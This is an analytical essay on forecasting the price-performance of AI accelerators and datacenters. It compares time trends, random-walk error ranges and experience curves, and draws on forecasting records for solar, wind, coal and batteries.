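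The 2026 series from Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. This is closer to what the average dollar bought than the older studies, which count every model of chip once, however few people bought it.

These rates don't apply to memory. In Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, memory capacity per dollar grew only 9% a year and memory bandwidth 8%. At 9% a year, capacity per dollar would grow 1.5x in five years, compared with 5.5x for 16-bit speed.

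### The choice of window

Epoch AI's 49% averages two very different periods. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year until the end of 2025. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending still went to the H100 and H200, whose price was falling slowly. By the end of 2025, 79% went to Blackwell chips.

The next table extends six versions of this series by five years. The last three rows are recalculated from the quarterly scores and spending that Epoch AI publishes for each chip. Two of them use the GB300's 8-bit speed to exclude its 4-bit advantage.

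| Window and method | Growth per year | Gain if it continues for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 1.3x |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | about 100% | 32x |
| All 12 quarters, fitted line | 49% | 7.3x |
| All 12 quarters, first and last only | 40% | 5.4x |
| All 12 quarters, fitted line, GB300 at 8 bits | 40% | 5.4x |
| All 12 quarters, first and last only, GB300 at 8 bits | 31% | 3.8x |

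Nobody would extend the trends in the first two rows for long, but a forecaster in mid-2024 had only the first and would have missed the jump that began within months. The other four rows are reasonable readings of the same sales, yet their five-year forecasts differ by a factor of almost two. The fitted line is steeper than the line between the end points partly because the first quarter of 2023 was slightly better than the next three, which gives the end-point method a higher starting point.

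Growth had nearly stopped again by the end of the series. The average rose about 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, or not at all if the GB300 is rated at 8 bits. Buyers had mostly finished moving to Blackwell, and Vera Rubin was not yet on sale. A window should therefore start and end at similar points in the transition between chip generations, and preferably cover several generations.

Other technologies provide good evidence that trend forecasts are more accurate when fitted to a longer window of past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. At each past date, they made a forecast using only the preceding years, then compared it with the actual later costs. Errors shrank steadily as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 years, the longest window for which they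 had enough data series.

A shorter window excludes older data that may describe a different product. A GPU from 2010 had no tensor cores or 16-bit arithmetic, and its buyers mostly wanted graphics. But three years of data cover only one change of generation, which the table shows is too little to determine the rate reliably. For dense 8-bit speed, a rate of about 1.4x a year is a better central estimate than 1.49x because both the 18-year Nvidia series and the recalculated 2023–2025 series support it.

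### Evidence for whole datacenters

The trend in chip price-performance applies to whole datacenters only if other costs per unit of computing fall as fast as the cost of the chips. Nesov's estimate in *Slowdown After 2028* that price-performance improves 1.42x a year is a rough check of this. Nesov compares an H100 system, at $45,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s of 16-bit speed, with a GB200 system at about $4 million per rack, or $55,000 per 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ($22,000 per 10^15), and counts two years between them.

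Every number in this calculation is uncertain. In the comments on the post, Nesov gave a more detailed estimate of the H100 cost, about $49,000 per chip: $33,800 for servers, about $10,000 for networking, and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. Using that figure would raise the growth rate to 1.48x. Counting two and a half years between the systems instead of two would lower it to 1.33x.

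The cost of the newer system is a larger source of uncertainty. Bernstein's October 2026 estimate for a GB200 site works out to about $85,000 per GPU. Combining that with Nesov's $45,000 for the H100 lowers the growth in price-performance to 1.15x a year. This rate is too low because the two estimates treat facility costs differently. Bernstein's includes about $28,000 per GPU for the facility, while Nesov's includes only $5,000. Estimating the H100's cost on Bernstein's basis would raise both that cost and the growth rate.

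Little other data is available. Bernstein's own figures for the GB200 and Vera Rubin, which use consistent costs for both, show price-performance improving 1.94x over roughly two years, or 1.39x a year. Pilz and colleagues' data on 57 supercomputers imply about 1.3x a year, but their costs exclude construction. The estimate of about 1.4x a year for datacenters is therefore based on three generations of hardware, and the cost of the oldest is an outsider's rough reconstruction. The datacenter trend agrees with the chip data, but it would be far too short and uncertain to extrapolate by itself.

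### Earlier forecasts and what followed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a draft report, often called Bio Anchors, on when AI might match human abilities. According to the passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra assumed that effective FLOP/s per dollar would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025, or growing 1.32x a year. Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs found almost the same rate, with a doubling time of 2.46 years.

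Two leading Nvidia chips provide a test of both forecasts: the A100, which came out in 2020, and the GB200, which began shipping about four and a half years later. In Epoch AI's data, which use each chip's price from around the time it first shipped in volume, the GB200 gave 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 did in early 2023. General prices rose about 17% between mid-2020 and early 2023, so the gain since the A100's launch was about 3.2x. Both forecasts imply a gain of about 3.5x over the same period.

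That is a good result, although it depends on estimated prices for two chips. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, also concludes that the forecast was close on the price of computing and on spending. The review argues that the report's estimated date for human-level AI was still far too late, mainly because Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the computing needed to train a model much more slowly than they did.

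According to the report, price-performance had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. Cotra chose a rate between this and the faster Moore's law of earlier decades. Extending the 2008–2018 rate from 2020 would have given a gain of 2.2x to 2.8x by late 2024, which was too low. The forecast's success is therefore evidence for using judgement informed by a long record rather than mechanically extrapolating from ten years of data. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also expected improvement to level off after about a millionfold gain on 2020, but that would take 50 years at the rate Cotra chose.

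Epoch AI was less successful at estimating its error range. In 2022 it called a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, but its 2026 series has a doubling time of 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3. The two results measure different things, and the recent one covers a single jump between generations. For 32-bit arithmetic, the trend to 2025 in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs implies a doubling time of about 2.5 years, which is still within the 2022 range. But that range was too narrow as a forecast of what an AI company's dollar would buy over the next few years.

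Older estimates varied even more. The studies that Epoch AI reviewed had doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years, or growth of 59% to 17% a year. Over five years, those rates give gains of 10x and 2.2x. Some of the spread came from poor data. Epoch AI found problems in the study with the fastest rate, by the Median Group, which has since corrected its estimates. Another study's 1.8-year doubling time for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic was based on nine data points. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, GPU speed would rise 25-fold every five years. Epoch AI found that this strongly overstated the long-run trend.

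### From a growth rate to a range

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Bio Anchors used single values for quantities such as the halving time of the price of computing. Using distributions instead would have made the model less overconfident. The intervals in the first table are not the distributions a forecaster needs. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66%, for example, describes how precisely 12 quarters of sales determine the growth rate from 2023 to 2025. Extending it for five years gives a range of 4.7x to 13x, which assumes that the same rate will hold and that nothing will move prices off the trend.

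Farmer and Lafond provide a formula that allows for both kinds of error. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. The same equations work for price-performance if the sign is reversed. Let y be the natural logarithm of price-performance. Then:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift (the average yearly change), n is a random shock with a mean of zero, and K is the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the shocks).

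Shocks have a lasting effect in a random walk, unlike in a fitted-line model. If a memory shortage makes hardware 20% more expensive, the fitted line implies that price-performance will return to its earlier trend, while the random walk implies that growth will continue from the new, lower level. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons, so a forecast should start from the latest observation rather than the end of the fitted line.

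The estimated drift is the average of the m yearly changes. These changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the estimate is that difference divided by m. The values in between affect only the estimate of K.

#### Where the variance formula comes from

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways.

First, a new shock arrives every year. Each has variance K², and independent variances add, so after τ years the shocks contribute K²τ.

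Second, the forecaster does not know the true drift and estimates it with the average of m yearly changes, which has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this error adds K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

The total is:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part is larger until the horizon reaches the length of the record, and the second is larger beyond that. With m = 3, the length of Epoch AI's recent series, the variance of a five-year forecast is exactly twice as large as with m = 15.

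#### A worked example

This example uses growth of 1.4x a year, 15 years of data, a five-year horizon and an assumed volatility of K = 0.25. With that volatility, growth falls between 1.09x and 1.80x in about two years out of three.

1. The median forecast is 1.4^5 = 5.4x.
2. The variance is 0.25² × (5 + 25/15) = 0.417, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.645.
3. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side, or 1.06 in natural logarithms. That is a factor of e^1.06 = 2.9.
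4. Dividing and multiplying the median by 2.9 gives a range of about 1.9x to 16x.

An estimate of K from the same 15 years may be wrong. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. The multiplier in step 3 rises from 1.645 to 1.76, and the range becomes 1.7x to 17x.

#### Good and bad years that come in runs

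The simple formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last. When Farmer and Lafond checked it against more than 6,000 past forecasts, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted. Each year's shock tended to be in the same direction as the previous year's. This pattern, called autocorrelation, makes errors build up faster because the shocks cancel out less.

Their correction lets part of each shock carry over into the following year. A parameter θ sets the size of that part. The bracket (τ + τ²/m), which they call A, gives way to:

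[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × A] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors at almost every horizon up to 20 years. In the worked example, A is 6.67. The terms in the round brackets come to 2.57, and 2.57 × 6.67 − 1.26 = 15.9. Dividing by 1.40 gives 11.4, which is 1.7 times A, so the variance is 1.7 times as large as before. The 90% range widens from 1.9x–16x to 1.3x–22x.

| Horizon | Median | 90% range, simple formula | 90% range, corrected |
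|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4x | 0.9x to 2.1x | 0.9x to 2.1x |
| 2 years | 2.0x | 1.1x to 3.6x | 0.9x to 4.1x |
| 5 years | 5.4x | 1.9x to 16x | 1.3x to 22x |
| 10 years | 29x | 5.4x to 155x | 3.1x to 270x |

The corrected range is safer because it fitted the historical record, though it is less clear why it fits. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, and statistical tests rejected that value as too low to explain the forecast errors. The larger θ used in the corrected range may partly reflect something else, such as lasting changes in a technology's rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond did not model such changes, but the errors they matched include their effects. The wider range therefore gives some protection to a forecaster who worries that tensor cores were a one-off gain.

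The tests probably make trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would fade. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

Switching to an experience curve, which ties cost to cumulative production instead of time, does little to reduce these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

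#### Estimating the volatility

With a long yearly series, the forecaster can calculate K directly from the yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price-performance. The forecaster subtracts the average change from each yearly change, squares the results, adds them up, divides by m − 1 and takes the square root.

A list of chips first has to be turned into a yearly series, for example by taking the median or spending-weighted average price-performance of each year's chips. The scatter of individual GPUs around a fitted line mostly shows that GPUs of good and poor value are on sale at the same time, so it is not K.

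The yearly series for AI hardware are too short to give a useful estimate of K. Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that the gain in 2025 was 91%. These two changes give K = 0.31, but Farmer and Lafond used at least four yearly changes, because with three the variance of the t distribution is infinite.

The alternative is to borrow K from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and fitted two curves to this relationship. For a technology improving 1.4x a year, the curves give volatilities of 0.28 and 0.23, so 0.25 is a reasonable middle value. Their three series closest to AI hardware have volatilities of 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. All three improved faster than 1.4x a year, so somewhat lower values would be normal for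 AI chips.

The five-year range is sensitive to the choice of K. With the correction for autocorrelation, K = 0.15 gives a range of 2.3x to 12x, while K = 0.35 gives 0.8x to 38x. Forecasters should report the value of K they used and show the range for at least one other value.

The range at K = 0.25 corresponds to average growth of between 1.06x and 1.85x a year, while the long-run rates that Epoch AI reviewed run from 1.17x to 1.59x. The wider range is reasonable because those rates are mostly averages over long periods, and five years gives good and bad years less time to even out. For example, Epoch AI's series grew 6% a year for a year and a half, then doubled yearly for the next year and a half. The corrected formula gives only about a one-in-three chance that growth over the next five years will average between 1.3x and 1.5x a year, the span of the recent published estimates.

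## How the two methods have scored on energy technologies

AI accelerators are so new that few forecasts of their cost are old enough to check. Solar panels, wind turbines and power plants have decades of cost data, which researchers have used to test forecasts based on time trends, expert judgement and, much less often, cost components.

### Time trends and experience curves

A time trend assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. As a formula:

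cost = a × (cumulative production)^−b

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^−b. For solar panels, b is about 0.38, so the cost has fallen about 23% per doubling. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it.

An experience curve relates cost to how much an industry has produced. To forecast the cost in 2030 from the curve, a forecaster must first predict how much the industry will have produced by then, and any error in that prediction carries over to the cost forecast.

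In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Like Farmer and Lafond, they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with later costs. The experience curve did best, and the time trend was close behind. A formula based on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, was worse at short horizons. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

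The choice between the two leading formulas mattered little. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison on 51 technologies. It fitted both rules to six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The experience curve was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but few forecasts extended that far. The table is calculated from that study's estimates for two energy technologies and the three products closest to AI hardware. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the part of the yearly change in log cost that each rule leaves unexplained.

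| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling | Unexplained, time trend | Unexplained, experience curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 47% | 0.31 | 0.36 |

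Adding data on the industry's production barely improves the fit in any row, and it worsens the fit for hard disks. Sahal explained why in 1979. If the logarithm of cost falls by μ each year and the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r, cost also follows an experience curve with b = μ ÷ r, so the two rules give the same forecast. Production has tended to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly because one good or bad year changes the total only slightly.

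The tests also give the experience curve an advantage, because they use actual production figures from the forecast period, which a real forecaster would not know. The time trend is therefore simpler and about as accurate for an ordinary forecast to a given date.

The near tie between the two methods is the best-supported result, but the later studies do not independently confirm it because the data overlap. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* started from the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used, and many of the series in both datasets are for chemicals. An earlier test by Alberth, on different data, found that the experience curve predicted far better than a time trend.

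#### Starting from an unusual price

Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, using data from 1977 to 2009. Costs rose in the last few years of that period, partly because materials became more expensive. They started the forecast from the fitted trend line, which was well below the latest cost, and predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents.

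*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the cost of solar systems fell 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, compared with a long-run rate of about 11% for panels. A random-walk forecast starting from the high cost of 2009 would probably have been too high. This is a reason to check how much of a starting price comes from a shortage, such as the memory shortage of 2026. Still, one case does not outweigh Farmer and Lafond's tests, which favoured starting from the latest observation.

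### When production growth slows

A time trend and an experience curve give different forecasts if production stops growing exponentially. This matters for AI hardware because Nesov projects in *Slowdown After 2028* that spending will level off while price-performance keeps growing 1.4x a year, which only the time trend allows.

Suppose the total computing capacity ever sold doubles every year while price-performance grows 1.4x a year. On an experience curve, each doubling then raises price-performance 1.4x, so b = log2(1.4) = 0.485. Now suppose spending stops growing. The amount that a fixed budget buys each year rises only as fast as price-performance. If z is cumulative production relative to its level when spending levelled off, then:

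dz/dt = 0.693 × z^b

The factor 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the growth rate at the start. The solution is:

z^(1−b) = 1 + 0.693 × (1 − b) × t

After five years, z is 7.3 and price-performance, which equals z^b, has risen 2.6x, compared with 5.4x under the time trend. After ten years, the gains are 4.2x and 29x, respectively. Under these assumptions, computing growth would slow much more than Nesov projected.

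The historical tests cannot show which forecast is right because, according to Nagy and colleagues, their database has too few technologies whose production did not grow exponentially. Other evidence is mixed. Cumulative production contained information that yearly output did not, which suggests that experience has some effect on costs. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites work by Magee and colleagues on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

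Falling costs may also increase production, since lower prices lead people to buy more. If so, a slowdown in production would slow the fall in costs by less than the experience curve predicts. The curve is therefore better as a pessimistic case for a period of flat spending than as the central forecast.

### Expert judgement and energy models

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists what a technology will cost in a future year and how uncertain they are. The specialists may think about materials, factories and wages, but they do not have to write down a calculation. A component cost model includes a calculation, so a poor record for expert elicitation does not necessarily imply a poor record for component models.

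In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert elicitations and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019, at horizons of up to ten years. They made the statistical forecasts with time trends and experience curves, as if forecasting from various past years.

The statistical forecasts did better than the experts' forecasts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work. Their medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

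Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector, a speedup that the experts did not foresee and the past data did not show. The six results are therefore related, and Meng and colleagues warn against assuming that statistical models will always be more accurate than experts.

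Surveys of wind power experts show the same bias. Costs fell much faster after a 2015 survey than its respondents had predicted. Respondents to a second survey in 2020, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, predicted future costs about half as high as the first group had. Fear of ridicule may be one reason for the bias. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast.

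#### The solar projections

The errors were larger in integrated assessment models, computer models of the economy, energy system and climate that inform climate policy. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Fall per year | Total fall in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
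| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Modelling teams call these outputs projections rather than forecasts because they usually show what would happen under a particular policy. But even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation projected solar costs far above the actual ones.

Many of these models use experience curves, so ignoring the trend doesn't fully explain their failure. Modellers also limited how quickly solar power could spread and set minimum costs for it. Without such limits, the models could project solar power growing faster than seemed physically or socially possible. Solar costs then repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums.

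Way and colleagues instead used an experience curve with error ranges. In tests on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the data covered a short period and were volatile. These tests again used actual later production, so they do not show how accurately cost and production could have been forecast together.

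The integrated assessment models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Assuming little change works for a technology that has stopped improving, but it led to very large forecast errors for solar power.

### Direct tests of component forecasts

Neither comparison tests a bottom-up forecast like the datacenter forecasts in earlier sections. Battery research should be a good place to find such tests, because engineers often estimate a battery's cost from its materials and manufacturing steps. In 2021 *Battery cost forecasting*, by Lukas Mauler and colleagues, identified 53 studies with cost estimates among more than 2,000 publications. It found large differences between the forecasts and attributed them to the studies' methods and assumptions.

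According to Energy Bulletin, the review grouped forecasts into bottom-up models, expert elicitations, experience-based forecasts, and projections from earlier literature. It combined 360 estimates into a path that reaches about $70 per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity in 2050. Combining forecasts shows how much they differ, but not which group is most accurate.

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from a hybrid method. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex the design of each part of a technology was and how much the part had to be customised for each site. Instead of asking the experts to predict the technology's cost, the researchers used past data on similar technologies to turn the ratings into ranges for how fast costs fall with experience.

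For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the test covers three technologies whose costs were already known, and wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. The projections combined experts' information about the parts with a rate of improvement taken from historical data, and the result supports that combination. It does not support forecasting the price of each part.

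#### Different assumptions about learning

A forecaster who divides a technology into parts must also decide whether experience with one part lowers the cost of others. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for electrolysers, reasonable models could give very different projections from the same learning rate, depending on whether they assumed that experience with one design, region or component lowered costs elsewhere.

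For example, suppose manufacturers have made 10 units, including 1 of a new design, and cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. They then make a second unit of the new design. If only experience with that design counts, its cumulative production has doubled and its cost falls 20%. If all experience counts equally, cumulative production has risen only from 10 to 11, and the cost falls 3%.

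### Coal power and the cost of fuel

Coal power is a case in which dividing the cost into parts would have prevented a large error. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Their formula has three parts:

cost per kWh = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) ÷ (energy in the coal × thermal efficiency) + (construction cost × capital recovery factor) ÷ yearly output

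Thermal efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that the plant turns into electricity. Construction cost and yearly output are both per kilowatt of capacity. The capital recovery factor is the same one used for datacenters, here with a 30-year life.

The inflation-adjusted cost of electricity fell 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose 57% by 2006. The table shows how much each cause contributed, in 2006 cents per kilowatt-hour.

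| Cause | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
| How fully plants were used | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Construction cost | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| Transport | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Coal price | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| Interest rates | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| **Total** | **−27.24** | **+1.76** |

More than half of the early fall in cost came from higher thermal efficiency. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the early 1960s the average had reached about a third, and it then stopped rising. The price of coal fluctuated but had no long-term trend.

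#### What a forecast in 1970 would have missed

We can use these figures to compare two simple forecasts that someone could have made in 1970. The cost that year was about 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and had been falling 3.3% a year since 1902. Extending that trend gives about 0.9 cents in 2006. The actual cost was 4.9 cents, more than five times as high.

Breaking the cost into components would have shown that 0.9 cents was implausible. Fuel usually made up 50–65% of the total, so even at 50% it cost about 1.5 cents in 1970. Reaching 0.9 cents would have required much cheaper coal or much more efficient plants, but coal prices had no downward trend and efficiency had been flat for about a decade. McNerney and colleagues describe this limit as a floor set by the price of coal.

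Leaving every component at its 1970 level would have given a forecast of 3.1 cents, 36% below the actual cost. That error is serious, though much smaller than the trend forecast's. The breakdown showed the limit on fuel savings, but it could not have shown that construction costs would double by 1987. New pollution controls were one reason for the increase, and researchers have only partly explained the rest.

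A floor can also move, as when higher coal prices alone raised the cost of electricity by 64% between 1968 and 1978. McNerney and colleagues could not rule out that the coal price is a random walk, in which case the best forecast is today's price. Way and colleagues agree that this forecast works for about a decade, but expect fuel prices to return towards their average over longer periods.

The contributions in the table also depend on one another. Construction cost per kilowatt fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, but this accounts for only 12% of the fall in the cost of electricity. Its contribution would have been much larger if the other components had not improved at the same time. A component's past share of progress is therefore a poor guide to how much it will matter in the future.

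### Why solar power fell through its floors

Coal power had a real cost floor, and the evidence for it was that the price of coal had shown no trend for over a century and plants had stopped becoming more efficient. The floors assumed for solar power were not real. They were fixed numbers imposed on a technology that was still improving, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for them.

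Depending on a purchased commodity does not always put a floor under a technology's cost. Solar cells also use purchased silicon, and a rise in its price made them more expensive in 2005 and 2006. This delayed the fall in the cost of solar panels but did not end it. McNerney and colleagues point out that most of the cost of solar-grade silicon comes from processing, which manufacturers can improve.

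In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) applied a similar method to solar panels. They wrote the cost as an equation, then calculated how much the change in each variable had contributed to the fall in cost. They treated these changes separately from the activities that caused them, such as research and learning by doing.

According to MIT News, the most important change in the panels themselves was higher conversion efficiency, the share of sunlight a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel spreads the cost of each square metre over more watts. Government policies that helped the market grow also played a critical role. A forecaster could use the equation to estimate the effect of a limit on efficiency, which isn't possible with a time trend alone.

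But the equation cannot predict which governments will support solar power or which companies will find better ways to make it. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the analysis leaves out chance interactions between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This objection is stronger against forecasting with the method than against explaining the past with it, because a cost equation can divide up a past fall in price whatever led people to act as they did.

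### How far the results carry to accelerators

Both methods are less reliable for AI hardware than for energy technologies, partly because the unit of computing performance is less consistent. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit stayed the same throughout the data. A kilowatt-hour meets that condition, but a FLOP/s in a 4-bit format is not equivalent to one in a 32-bit format.

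McNerney and colleagues cite the Ford Model T as a warning. Its cost followed an experience curve closely until Ford replaced it with better cars that cost more. A trend in accelerator prices could break in the same way when buyers begin to need something different, such as more memory per chip.

Another problem is that many of the records in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* are prices, which mislead when margins change. That risk is larger for a supplier as profitable as Nvidia. If competition reduced Nvidia's margin from the 70% in Bernstein's model to 50%, the price of a GPU would fall from $55,000 to $33,000 and the cost of a whole Vera Rubin site would fall 14%. Fitting a trend through that change would count a one-off price cut as part of the yearly rate of improvement.

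Having few sellers also makes it hard to decide which experience to count. TSMC gains experience from every advanced chip it makes, including those for phones, while Nvidia gains it only from its own designs. As the electrolyser example shows, this choice can change a forecast severalfold. This difficulty is another reason to use a time trend for accelerators, unless the purpose is to study a change in production.

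The direction of past forecasting errors for one technology is a poor guide to the direction for another, so underestimates of progress in solar power do not by themselves justify raising an estimate for accelerators. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, but researchers pay particular attention to those technologies because they became cheap. Way and colleagues point out that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. The cost of carbon capture has not fallen in 50 years, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

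An error range taken from energy technologies would also be too narrow for accelerators, because computer hardware has been more volatile than solar panels or wind turbines.

The lesson from coal applies better to AI datacenters because it depends on arithmetic rather than on the number of sellers. A coal plant's fuel cost is divided by its thermal efficiency, just as a datacenter's building and electricity costs are divided by its computing per watt. In coal power, efficiency stopped improving about ten years before the total cost stopped falling, so an early sign was visible in the cost breakdown but not in the total. That sign has not yet appeared for AI datacenters, since computing per watt rose 2.1x between Nvidia's GB200 and Vera Rubin.

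## Whether the long-run trend can be rebuilt from its parts

Forecasters can use a cost breakdown to see that an improvement is running out, as they could have for coal power in 1970. It is harder to use a breakdown to predict the rate of improvement over 20 years, because the forecaster has to name advances that engineers have not made yet. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028* in 2025, Nesov and several readers argued about whether anyone can do this. The answer affects every forecast that goes much beyond 2030, since contracts and product plans don't extend that far.

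### Why Nesov relies on the trend

Nesov concluded that for dates as distant as 2045, "only the abstract trend itself has anchor nature", where an anchor is a starting value that a forecaster then adjusts. Nesov suspects that one-time gains made up much of the progress under Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing as manufacturers fitted more transistors on a chip. Forecasters at different times know about different gains, and each knows about only a few, so a forecast that adds up only the known gains will be too low. Adding a known gain to the trend may make a forecast too high, because similar gains produced the trend.

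Nvidia's datacenter GPUs illustrate both errors. Without the tenfold jump from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, their 16-bit speed per dollar would have grown about 1.24x a year instead of 1.41x. Over 20 years, the two rates give gains of about 75x and 960x. A forecaster who uses the lower rate assumes that nothing comparable to tensor cores will appear in that time. One who uses the higher rate and then adds the next big speed-up on top assumes that such jumps will become more common.

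Chip manufacturing has had similar substitutions. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, the date for an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines on a chip) in an industry roadmap has moved from 2028 to 2033. In the meantime, manufacturers can make each cell smaller without finer lines by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. The essay leaves open whether shrinking has reached a plateau or manufacturers simply found easier gains to take first, and only the second explanation is a reason to expect the trend to continue.

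Nesov also gave an example of a gain that a forecast based only on chips would miss. Suppose an AI company spends $200 billion on datacenters every two years, $140 billion of it on hardware and $60 billion on buildings, power and cooling. Once new hardware stops needing more power and cooling than the old, the company can keep its buildings and replace only the hardware. The same $200 billion would then buy 43% more hardware, which equals about one year of progress at 1.4x a year.

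### A reconstruction from chip area

The most complete attempt to rebuild the trend came from romeo, a commenter who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It began with the supply of chips instead of spending:

compute = computing per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of that area in one training system

For the next three years, romeo expected these factors to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. They don't include longer training runs, which would add to the total.

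Two of the three factors cannot keep growing at that pace. One system's share of all chips cannot exceed 100%, and AI chip production was growing partly by taking factory capacity from other products. romeo estimated that AI used 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, while Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the AI share of chip factory capacity at about 15%. Starting from 15%, growth of 1.65x a year would use all of that capacity in less than four years. For the longer run, romeo therefore expected growth of 1.3x in chip production and 1.2x in computing per unit of area, which multiply to 1.56x.

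Nesov's 1.4x for price-performance and 1.1x for spending give almost the same total for 2028 to 2045. The 1.1x came from comparing company budgets across 25 years. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and the largest technology companies of 2025 could spend about $80 billion a year.

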